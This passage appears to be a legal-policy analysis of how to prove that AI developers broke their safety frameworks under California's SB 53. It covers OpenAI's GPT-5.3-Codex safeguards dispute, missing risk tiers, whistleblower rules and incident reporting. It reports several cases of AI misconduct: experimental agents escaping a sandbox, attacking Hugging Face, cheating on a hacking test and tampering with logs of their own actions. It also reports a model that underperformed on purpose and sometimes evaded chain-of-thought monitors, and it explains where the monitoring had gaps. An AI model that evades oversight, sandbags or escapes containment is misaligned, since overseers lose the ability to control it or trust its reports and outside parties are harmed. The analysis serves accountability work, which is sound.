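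OpenAI's formal position on the rating was more cautious than Altman's public statement. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" threshold, but was treating it as "high" as a precaution because it could not rule this out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity evaluations: professional-level hacking challenges, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. It succeeded in 80% of the simulated network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI could argue that a precautionary rating does not trigger the clause, but the card's statement that the rating was "activating the associated safeguards" would weaken that argument.

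The best evidence that safeguards were missing also comes from the card. OpenAI said it had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, meaning it did not check actions before the model carried them out. The company conceded that such monitoring did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. According to Fortune (2026), the mitigations OpenAI listed at launch were safety training, automated monitoring, trusted access for advanced capabilities, and enforcement backed by threat intelligence. Most of these target malicious users.

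This is a useful admission, but it covers only one safeguard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists five kinds of argument that could show the company is protected against a misaligned model: the model cannot act autonomously, it has good values, it reliably follows instructions, people and other AI systems oversee it effectively, or the system's design denies it the means to cause harm. Inadequate monitoring undermines the argument from oversight, but OpenAI could still make any of the other four. The card gives no figure for how many employees used GPT-5.3-Codex, so an outsider has to infer that internal use was "large-scale" from OpenAI's description of a large monitoring system covering all internal use of Codex through standard software.

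OpenAI replied that it had not needed the safeguards. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to be necessary only when "high" cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to realise a serious threat, such as a cyberattack. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed OpenAI's full testing process and had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

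The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the framework, but in the table column that describes the risk at each level, not the one that lists the safeguards. There OpenAI describes how a model that combined long-range autonomy with the ability to get around sandboxing (confinement to an isolated environment) or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI can argue that the safeguards exist to address this risk and serve no purpose where it cannot arise. Another part of the framework supports OpenAI's position a little, since it lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model that is also "high" or "critical" in some category.

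On the wording alone, the critics seem to have the better case. The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy, and OpenAI could have added one, since it put other conditions there, such as "for large-scale internal deployment". Lack of autonomy is also the first in the list of five arguments, which suggests that OpenAI was supposed to prove it in a Safeguards Report and could not treat it as a reason to skip the report.

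Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the clause "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. An earlier reading is more valuable as evidence, because its author had no stake in the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, posted on the forum LessWrong before the release, summarised the rule as the Midas Project later did, with no mention of autonomy, but added the word "probably". A court would have to decide whose understanding of the clause counts, and whether an explanation OpenAI published with the model can affect a promise it made ten months earlier.

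If OpenAI's reading prevailed, the argument would move to whether the model had long-range autonomy. The published evidence is mixed:

- OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours.
- The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.
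- Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore could not prove that the model lacked such autonomy. That is a fair criticism of the company's caution, but in a lawsuit the state would normally have to prove that the trigger occurred. If autonomy is part of the trigger, the lack of a good test makes this harder to prove.

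The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. California's Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards. The hack makes their question more pressing, but it involved experimental models months later, so it cannot show what protections covered GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

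### The September 2026 allegation: missing risk tiers

The second allegation concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of these, OpenAI defines three tiers of increasing danger. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published no tiers for three releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the system cards for these models do not mention the tiers. The group counted at least three violations. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that companies are free to choose their rules but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

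OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was its foundation and that the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". These statements do not establish whether OpenAI had assigned tiers internally.

OpenAI clearly omitted the tiers, but it is less clear whether it had a duty to publish them. In the framework, OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". That is looser than the commitment Forlini describes, which is to give each new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it calls an exploratory area, so it could not have assigned one. It also does not expressly promise to publish tier numbers.

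The state would have to derive the duty from several provisions. OpenAI says in the framework that it reviews the tiers for each risk category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It also says that it documents the results of its risk assessments in what SB 53 calls transparency reports and publishes details at launch in system cards "or in other reporting". If a tier is the result of an assessment, the summary of results that SB 53 requires is arguably incomplete without it.

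For some risks, OpenAI can answer that it published the same information under another name, and a court might regard the missing tier labels as a technicality. OpenAI's description of the third cyber tier is almost word for word its definition of "critical" in the Preparedness Framework, so a reader who knows that Astra is "critical" can work out the tier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "high" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, which closely matches the second tier.

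Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. The closest is AI self-improvement, which measures how much a model speeds up AI research. The Midas Project's complaint centred on this gap, which could matter for Astra. One mark of the second loss-of-control tier is that a model can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). OpenAI reported in the Astra card that, when told to evade monitoring in tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could "sometimes" evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI considers that reliable evasion. OpenAI could reply that it published the underlying results, and that the framework describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

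The state could bring a case without knowing what happened inside the company. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under the framework but left out the result, the state could allege an incomplete report. It could allege a departure from the framework if OpenAI made no such assessment. A prosecutor could plead both and use discovery to find out which was true. OpenAI's best defence to both would be that its alignment tests were the assessment, that the system card summarised them, and that no tier number was needed.

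### What the public record can prove

Once a court accepts that OpenAI had to publish the tiers, the rest of the September case is simple. Anyone can search the three system cards, and a dated copy of each is enough to prove the omission. The phrase "or in other reporting" means the investigator must look beyond the cards, but not everywhere, because SB 53 requires the report to be published "clearly and conspicuously" on the developer's website. A developer also could not easily explain an undisclosed omission later as a security redaction, because it should normally have disclosed the redaction at the time.

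The February case would be incomplete even if the court adopted the Midas Project's reading of the clause. The public record contains a rating, an admission about monitoring and a launch announcement that mentions no specific protection against misalignment. An outsider can infer from these that the safeguards were missing, but OpenAI may have had safeguards that it never described. To settle the question, the state would need the Safeguards Report, if there was one, or a witness who knew that none existed.

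Complaints about a failure to publish are strongest when a statute directly requires publication. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that The Midas Project has also argued that SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency reports. If SB 53 covers the company and the model, the state only has to show that the model was available to customers and that the company's website had no report, without having to interpret a framework.

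A developer's public statements can also be compared with each other. Gallagher gives the example of Google, which promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, but later added that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

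The jump in the score is good evidence that the update triggered Google's promise to test. The timing of the next release is much weaker evidence about which model customers had been using, because a company can have two products close to completion at once. If Google did run the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise, even though the public could not see the results. Because Google's answers shifted, an investigator can ask for the date of each evaluation and the exact model version tested.

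The Midas Project's cases do not show how often developers keep their promises. Gallagher's review covers alleged failures at four companies, chosen by a group that campaigns for stricter rules, and does not count the promises kept. It cites an expert review, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 and that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

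## What employees and former employees can prove

An employee who worked on OpenAI's safeguards in February would probably know whether the company had a Safeguards Report for GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 protects such people from retaliation to encourage them to come forward, but ordinary rules of evidence still govern what their accounts can prove in court.

### Whom SB 53 protects

The whistleblower provisions that SB 53 added to California's Labor Code mainly protect a "covered employee". The text in AGORA's archive defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that this could be read to include anyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident, or only the members of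 a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. An employee can report a departure from the framework on the second ground. The employee does not have to be right. Suppose an engineer sees that the evaluation schedule has no entry for a promised biological-weapons test and reports that nobody ran it. Even if another team had run it, the developer may not punish her for a reasonable mistake.

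A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, who has a hotline for this, to a federal authority, to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI notes that the act does not define "federal authority", which may not include members of Congress. It also notes that the act does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent, so an employee who takes the same facts to a newspaper may have no protection.

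Employees who are not "covered" can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a reasonably suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. Covered status therefore rarely matters for reporting a departure from the framework, but it does matter for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, such as when a developer follows a framework that is too weak for the model.

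Neither law covers contractors. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, legislators removed them from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed. LawAI points out that AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The law may therefore not protect the person who knows that a test never happened, although a long-term, full-time contractor could argue in court that they were really an employee.

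SB 53 does not mention former employees. If a developer fires an employee for making a report, that person can still sue, but it is unclear whether the act protects someone who first reports after leaving. Contractors and former employees can testify even if the act does not protect them, and a private confidentiality agreement does not excuse them from answering a subpoena.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to all industries, is broader than California's general law. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public even when no law has been broken. LawAI notes that a danger to one person can be enough, which is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. From January 2027, a developer's departure from its own safety framework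 will also violate New York law, so workers there should be able to report it under section 740.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by January 2026. That month, *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), an article from the California legal-education publisher CEB, contrasted SB 53 with "stalled federal proposals".

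### The anonymous internal channel

A large developer must also run a "reasonable internal process" that lets covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone accused in the report.

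An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, which is a lower bar than reasonable cause. LawAI warns that an employee whose belief is honest but not reasonable may use the channel but has no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company works out who they are. The act does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify them, which may not be difficult in a small team.

The channel can also help the state because it leaves dated records. Suppose the engineer reports on 8 March that the biological-weapons test has not happened, and the developer releases the model on 10 March. Her report does not prove that she was right, but it proves that the company received a warning before the release. That could increase the penalty and would make it harder for the developer to argue that it later claimed full compliance in good faith.

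Outsiders may never learn that an employee has made a report to the state. California's public-records law does not cover these reports, and from 2027 the Attorney General will publish only anonymised totals once a year.

### From a tip to testimony

A tip is usually a lead rather than evidence, especially if it is anonymous and nobody can question its author. It can give the Attorney General grounds for an investigative subpoena. If the author comes forward, an investigator interviews them, separates what they did and saw from what others told them, and asks for dates, names and records that would confirm the account.

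The witness can then sign a declaration under penalty of perjury, which California courts accept in place of a sworn statement. The state could use it to request an early injunction or to oppose the developer's attempt to end the case before trial. A declaration is rarely enough at trial, because the developer has a right to cross-examine the witness. The witness therefore has to testify in court or at a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. By that point, the developer will know who the witness is.

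Under section 702 of California's Evidence Code, ordinary witnesses may testify only about things they know personally. An engineer can testify that she ran a test, but not that her team skipped one if she only heard about it. If she testifies that it was her job to run a test and she didn't, that proves only that she didn't run it, and the developer can reply that someone else did. To prove that nobody ran it, the state would want a witness who knew about all the testing, such as the manager who scheduled every evaluation.

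Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that it is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies. "Dan told me they skipped the test" is hearsay if the state offers it to prove that they skipped the test, but not if the state offers it only to prove that the listener was warned. If Dan told the head of safety this on 8 March, and she announced two days later that every test was complete, the conversation helps to show what she knew.

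One exception covers a party's own statements, but it can be hard to decide whose words count as a company's. Under section 1222 of the Evidence Code, California's courts require that the company authorised the person to speak for it on the subject. Federal courts also accept what employees said about matters within their jobs while they worked there. California filed its lawsuit against OpenAI in a state court, and a penalty case under SB 53 would probably start in one too. The table applies these rules to five invented statements.

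| Statement | Can the state use it to prove that nobody ran the test? |
|---|---|
| An engineer in court: "It was my job, and I didn't run it" | Yes, but someone else may have run it |
| An engineer in court: "I heard they skipped it" | No; the state needs the person she heard it from |
| A junior engineer's chat message at the time: "we skipped bio" | Probably not in a California court, unless another exception applies; probably yes in a federal one |
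| An email from the head of safety to the board: "we skipped bio" | Probably yes in both |
| A former employee's post after resigning: "they skipped bio" | No; the author has to testify |

The state can get around the problem with the chat message by calling its author as a witness. If she denies that the team skipped the test, California law generally allows the state to use her message as evidence that it did.

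Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a private lawsuit, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week. It quotes an unnamed employee who said that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process". In this form the quotation is hearsay, and it does not identify a test or a rule. It also concerns a model that OpenAI released in 2024, before SB 53 existed. But an investigator could check the claim about the party by comparing the date of the invitation with the dates of the test results.

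### What an employee may hand over

SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing a contract that stops a covered employee from giving information to the recipients listed in the act. Under Section 1102.5, employers also may not prevent any employee from reporting suspected violations to the government. A confidentiality agreement therefore cannot lawfully stop an engineer from telling the Attorney General about a missing test.

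Handing over documents is riskier than describing what one knows, because SB 53 protects the disclosure of "information" and does not address whether an employee may copy files. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person, including a contractor, is not liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act does not cover leaks to journalists or excuse unlawful access to files, and a company might still sue for breach of contract over bulk copying. Messages to and from the company's lawyers are especially risky because they may be privileged, in which case the state might have to return them.

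An informant's safest course is often to describe a document without taking it. A tip that "leadership puts launches ahead of safety" gives an investigator almost nothing to check. A tip that "the evaluation tracker for the March release lists the biological test as not started, and Dan's team keeps the tracker" identifies a record, its contents and who keeps it. The state can then subpoena the tracker. If it matches the tip, the case depends much less on the informant's memory or motives, and the informant may never have to testify.

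Public warnings from AI employees have usually been vague. In 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter objecting to confidentiality agreements that, they said, stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for offering few details, although the agreements may partly explain the lack of detail. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General also quotes current and former employees who warn that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control, but this prediction does not help to prove that OpenAI broke a rule.

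### What a retaliation claim proves

An employee who sues for retaliation has a lighter burden than the Attorney General has in a departure case. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, she must first show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though not necessarily the only one. The burden then shifts to the developer to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never made the report. The court can issue a temporary order protecting her while the case continues and, if she wins, order the developer to pay her legal fees. LawAI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent.

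Winning a retaliation case does not prove that the developer departed from its framework, because the court has to decide only whether the employee had reasonable cause for her belief and why the company punished her. An engineer who thought a test had been skipped because she misread the evaluation schedule could win even though the developer had run it. The shift in the burden of proof also does not carry over to a penalty case. Still, a retaliation case can produce sworn testimony and internal documents that help the state.

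In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three maintain that they stayed within the mandates of their jobs and that the company was writing its policies for the investigation as it went along. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo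 and a public statement.

METR is not among the recipients SB 53 lists, so sharing information with it would probably not support a retaliation claim under the act. The researchers would need to point to a report they made to a superior or a public authority. Their letter does not accuse OpenAI of breaking a specific clause of its framework, and proving that the firings were unjust would not prove that OpenAI departed from the framework. The researchers could be more useful to the state as witnesses. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Someone in that job might know whether GPT-5.3-Codex ever had a Safeguards Report for misalignment.

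### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Two other insiders resigned and criticised their companies in public that autumn. Neither man's reported statements identify a framework clause that his company broke.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September. Huamani (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI and believed that AI companies were not acting responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that the developers sincerely think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune (2026) reports that two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported some of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed about the danger but said he believed the company "is trying its best". Hubinger was giving a personal view, so a court would be unlikely to treat it as a statement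 by Anthropic.

Coxon's most specific point about testing, made in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), is that models now know when they are being tested. If so, a model may behave better in an evaluation than in use, and a good safety score means less. But a developer can run every test it promised and still have this problem. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), he was due to testify before the City Council on 5 October. California would normally have to call him as a witness itself to use what he knows in a penalty case.

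David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. He announced his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, quotes his argument that releasing models and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint as about culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

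Robinson may be a stronger witness than his essay suggests because of his job. He may know which test results reached the people writing the reports, which they left out and who approved the final text. If the 12 launches included GPT-5.3-Codex, he might also know who wrote the note in its system card about the framework's ambiguous wording, and whether anyone at OpenAI had read the clause that way before the model reached "high". The state could then ask for the drafts.

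## What incident reports and risk summaries can prove

SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about certain accidents and about the risks of the models they use in-house. These reports can help prove that a developer departed from its framework, but they cover few events and the public cannot read them.

### When a developer must report an incident

Most accidents fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm. Only the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, can apply without harm.

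Under the text in AGORA's archive, the report need only give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer does not have to say which safeguards were in place, when its staff first noticed a problem, or whether it had followed its framework. A report therefore proves that the developer knew of the incident by the filing date and considered it critical, but it proves little about compliance with the framework. If the developer later amends the report, the two versions also show what it learned in between.

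New York will give developers less time than California. The table's California entries come from the statute, and its New York entries come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

| | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
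| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours |

California's enacted text counts the 15-day deadline from the discovery of an incident, although the State Assembly's analysis of the bill counts it from the incident itself. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report an incident months afterwards and still be on time. A developer in California might also argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until managers had finished investigating. That argument would be harder to make in New York, where the deadline can start running before anyone makes a formal decision. A court there would look at the alerts and messages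 that staff had seen, which are also the records an investigator needs to show what the developer knew.

Developers and members of the public report incidents through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. State officials may pass the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. An outsider who has seen no report therefore cannot conclude that the developer failed to file one. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local).

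### Summaries of risk from internal use

The quarterly summaries that large developers send to Cal OES may be more useful than incident reports, because a developer must send them even if nothing has gone wrong. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. New York will require similar summaries, which will also be confidential.

SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain. It requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment has nothing to send. A missing summary can still be evidence of a violation if the developer's framework promises an assessment. For example, a developer might promise to assess every model before its engineers start using it, but send Cal OES no summary for a model they have used for six months. Unless the developer agreed to a longer reporting schedule or covered the model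 in a summary of a related one, it either skipped the assessment or failed to report it. Both would violate SB 53.

A summary also records what the developer told the state and when. Suppose a developer writes in a June summary that it monitors all its internal agents, but its logs show that monitoring was off for a third of them. The logs might prove a departure, and the summary might be a false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. SB 53's ban on such statements also covers those that aren't public.

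### From an accident to a departure

Neither an accident nor a clean record proves whether a developer followed its framework. A developer can keep every promise and still have an accident because of a flaw that nobody knew about. A developer that skips a promised biological-weapons test on a harmless model has departed from its framework without causing an accident.

How much an accident proves depends on how often such accidents happen to developers that keep their promises. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% suspicion that a promised safeguard was missing, and that an accident happens in 10% of cases without the safeguard and 2% of cases with it. After an accident, the probability that the safeguard was missing rises to 56%. If accidents happen in 4% of cases with the safeguard, it rises only to 38%. If no accident happens, the probability barely moves, from 20% to about 19%. These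 figures are invented, and nobody has good ones for frontier AI, so an investigator has to establish the facts directly:

1. Which promise covered the situation?
2. What safeguards were actually in place?
3. What did the developer know, and when?

The state can win a penalty without proving what the developer knew, but some promises, such as one to pause a test after a serious alert, apply only once the developer learns a particular fact.

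### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

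Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore describes the exclusion too broadly when it says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

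The state could therefore argue that the fourth category applied. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that OpenAI invited to study the incident, found that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with logs of their own actions. They published this finding on 26 August, after Snow spoke. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which is not clearly part of its "controls or monitoring". The state would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow's view would probably carry weight with a court but would not bind it.

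In August, OpenAI proposed that SB 53 cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, The Next Web reported. That wording would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face.

#### Which promise applied

By July, OpenAI had adopted the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. In a 28 July update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it would review the events under its Preparedness Framework, which is probably not enforceable under the act. To prove a departure, the state would need a promise in the Frontier Governance Framework that covered models under evaluation. OpenAI could argue that a promise about "internal deployment" or "internal use" does not cover tests.

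How much the escape proves would also depend on the wording of the promise. If OpenAI had promised that no model would reach the internet during a test, the escape alone would show a departure. If it had promised only to test its sandboxes before using them, the escape would prove little, because OpenAI says it had tested and validated this one.

#### What was in place

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is fairly specific about the missing safeguards. Before the incident, the company monitored models' chains of thought in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations involved. It had also left out protections that it gives customers, such as safety classifiers, to measure the models' full hacking ability.

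OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a separate test, it found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results suggest that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with tools it already had or soon developed, but they do not show that it had promised to use those tools in its evaluations.

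#### What OpenAI knew and when

OpenAI's account, Axios and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, together give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about suspicious agent activity; on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
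| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; it later makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
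| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI says that its own security team found the activity and that OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. Under either account, Hugging Face's public announcement could have come first. The companies' messages between 16 and 21 July should show whether anyone at Hugging Face pointed OpenAI to its own agents before the alert.

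The earlier warnings matter more for proving a departure. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was, even though another team had seen it in May. Even if that explains the failure, it may not protect the company, because section 2332 of California's Civil Code generally treats a company as knowing what its employees knew and should have passed on. If OpenAI had promised to investigate any escape from a test environment, the state could argue that the company's duty to investigate began in May.

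The outside investigation leaves this question open. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They also studied only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but not of what managers knew. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The state would need the monitoring logs or a witness to prove that.

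#### What OpenAI had told the public

The introduction to California's complaint summarises OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments without quoting them. To prove deception, the state would have to identify exact statements and compare them with what OpenAI knew when it made them.

OpenAI had also admitted, in its February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, that its monitoring of internal coding agents did not check actions before they happened. That makes it hard to claim that OpenAI had promised perfect oversight, although the card was not about hacking evaluations.

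In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said that its benchmarks ran in a "highly isolated environment", but it also announced the escape, so readers would have known that the isolation had failed. The state could more plausibly object that OpenAI did not mention the warnings from May and June. Whether that omission was misleading would depend partly on whether the people who wrote the statement knew of the warnings. OpenAI called its findings preliminary at the time and disclosed the May sightings five weeks later.

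### The counts of 80 and 27

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If all 27 are among the more than 80, these figures leave more than 53 undisclosed.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the incidents "misalignment" and said the company takes it seriously. In the remarks Barmann quotes, he does not dispute the figures or explain why they differ.

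The two counts may not measure the same thing. OpenAI could have counted the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, or as five if it also counted each of the four accounts on other services that the models used in connection with the attack. If it counted each agent separately, the total would be about 700. One list may include every forbidden internet connection, while the other includes only cases in which an outside party suffered a breach. OpenAI may also have treated tests by other organisations separately. In a disclosure about outside evaluations, it said the UK's AI Security Institute had told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another lab had sometimes gone beyond the scope of a test.

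An investigator would therefore need both lists, the definition used for each, and the dates when each incident happened and when OpenAI discovered it. California may not have these details yet, since it alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents OpenAI knew of. The phrase "lost control" may also be the state's wording rather than OpenAI's.

With that information, the state could test three possible claims.

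Leaving incidents off its public list is misleading only if OpenAI said or implied that the list was complete, or said something else that the undisclosed incidents contradict. On 28 July, for example, OpenAI said that it had not identified any other activity as severe or large as the attack on Hugging Face. That statement would be false if OpenAI already knew of even one comparable incident. Minor incidents would not make it false, however many there were, nor would incidents that OpenAI found later when it searched old test records.

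To prove that OpenAI missed a required report, someone would have to show that at least one undisclosed incident met SB 53's definition and that OpenAI did not report it within the 15-day deadline. Cal OES did not think the attack on Hugging Face qualified, so smaller break-outs are unlikely to qualify on the basis of damage alone. However, the definition's fourth category depends on deception, so a small incident could still count. Cal OES can check whether OpenAI reported such an incident, but the public cannot.

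The dates of the incidents matter more than their number for proving a departure from the framework. If dozens of them happened before July and OpenAI knew of them, they would help to show that it continued testing after repeated containment failures. If OpenAI found most of them in August while reviewing old records, the count may partly reflect how thoroughly it searched.

### Anthropic's disclosures

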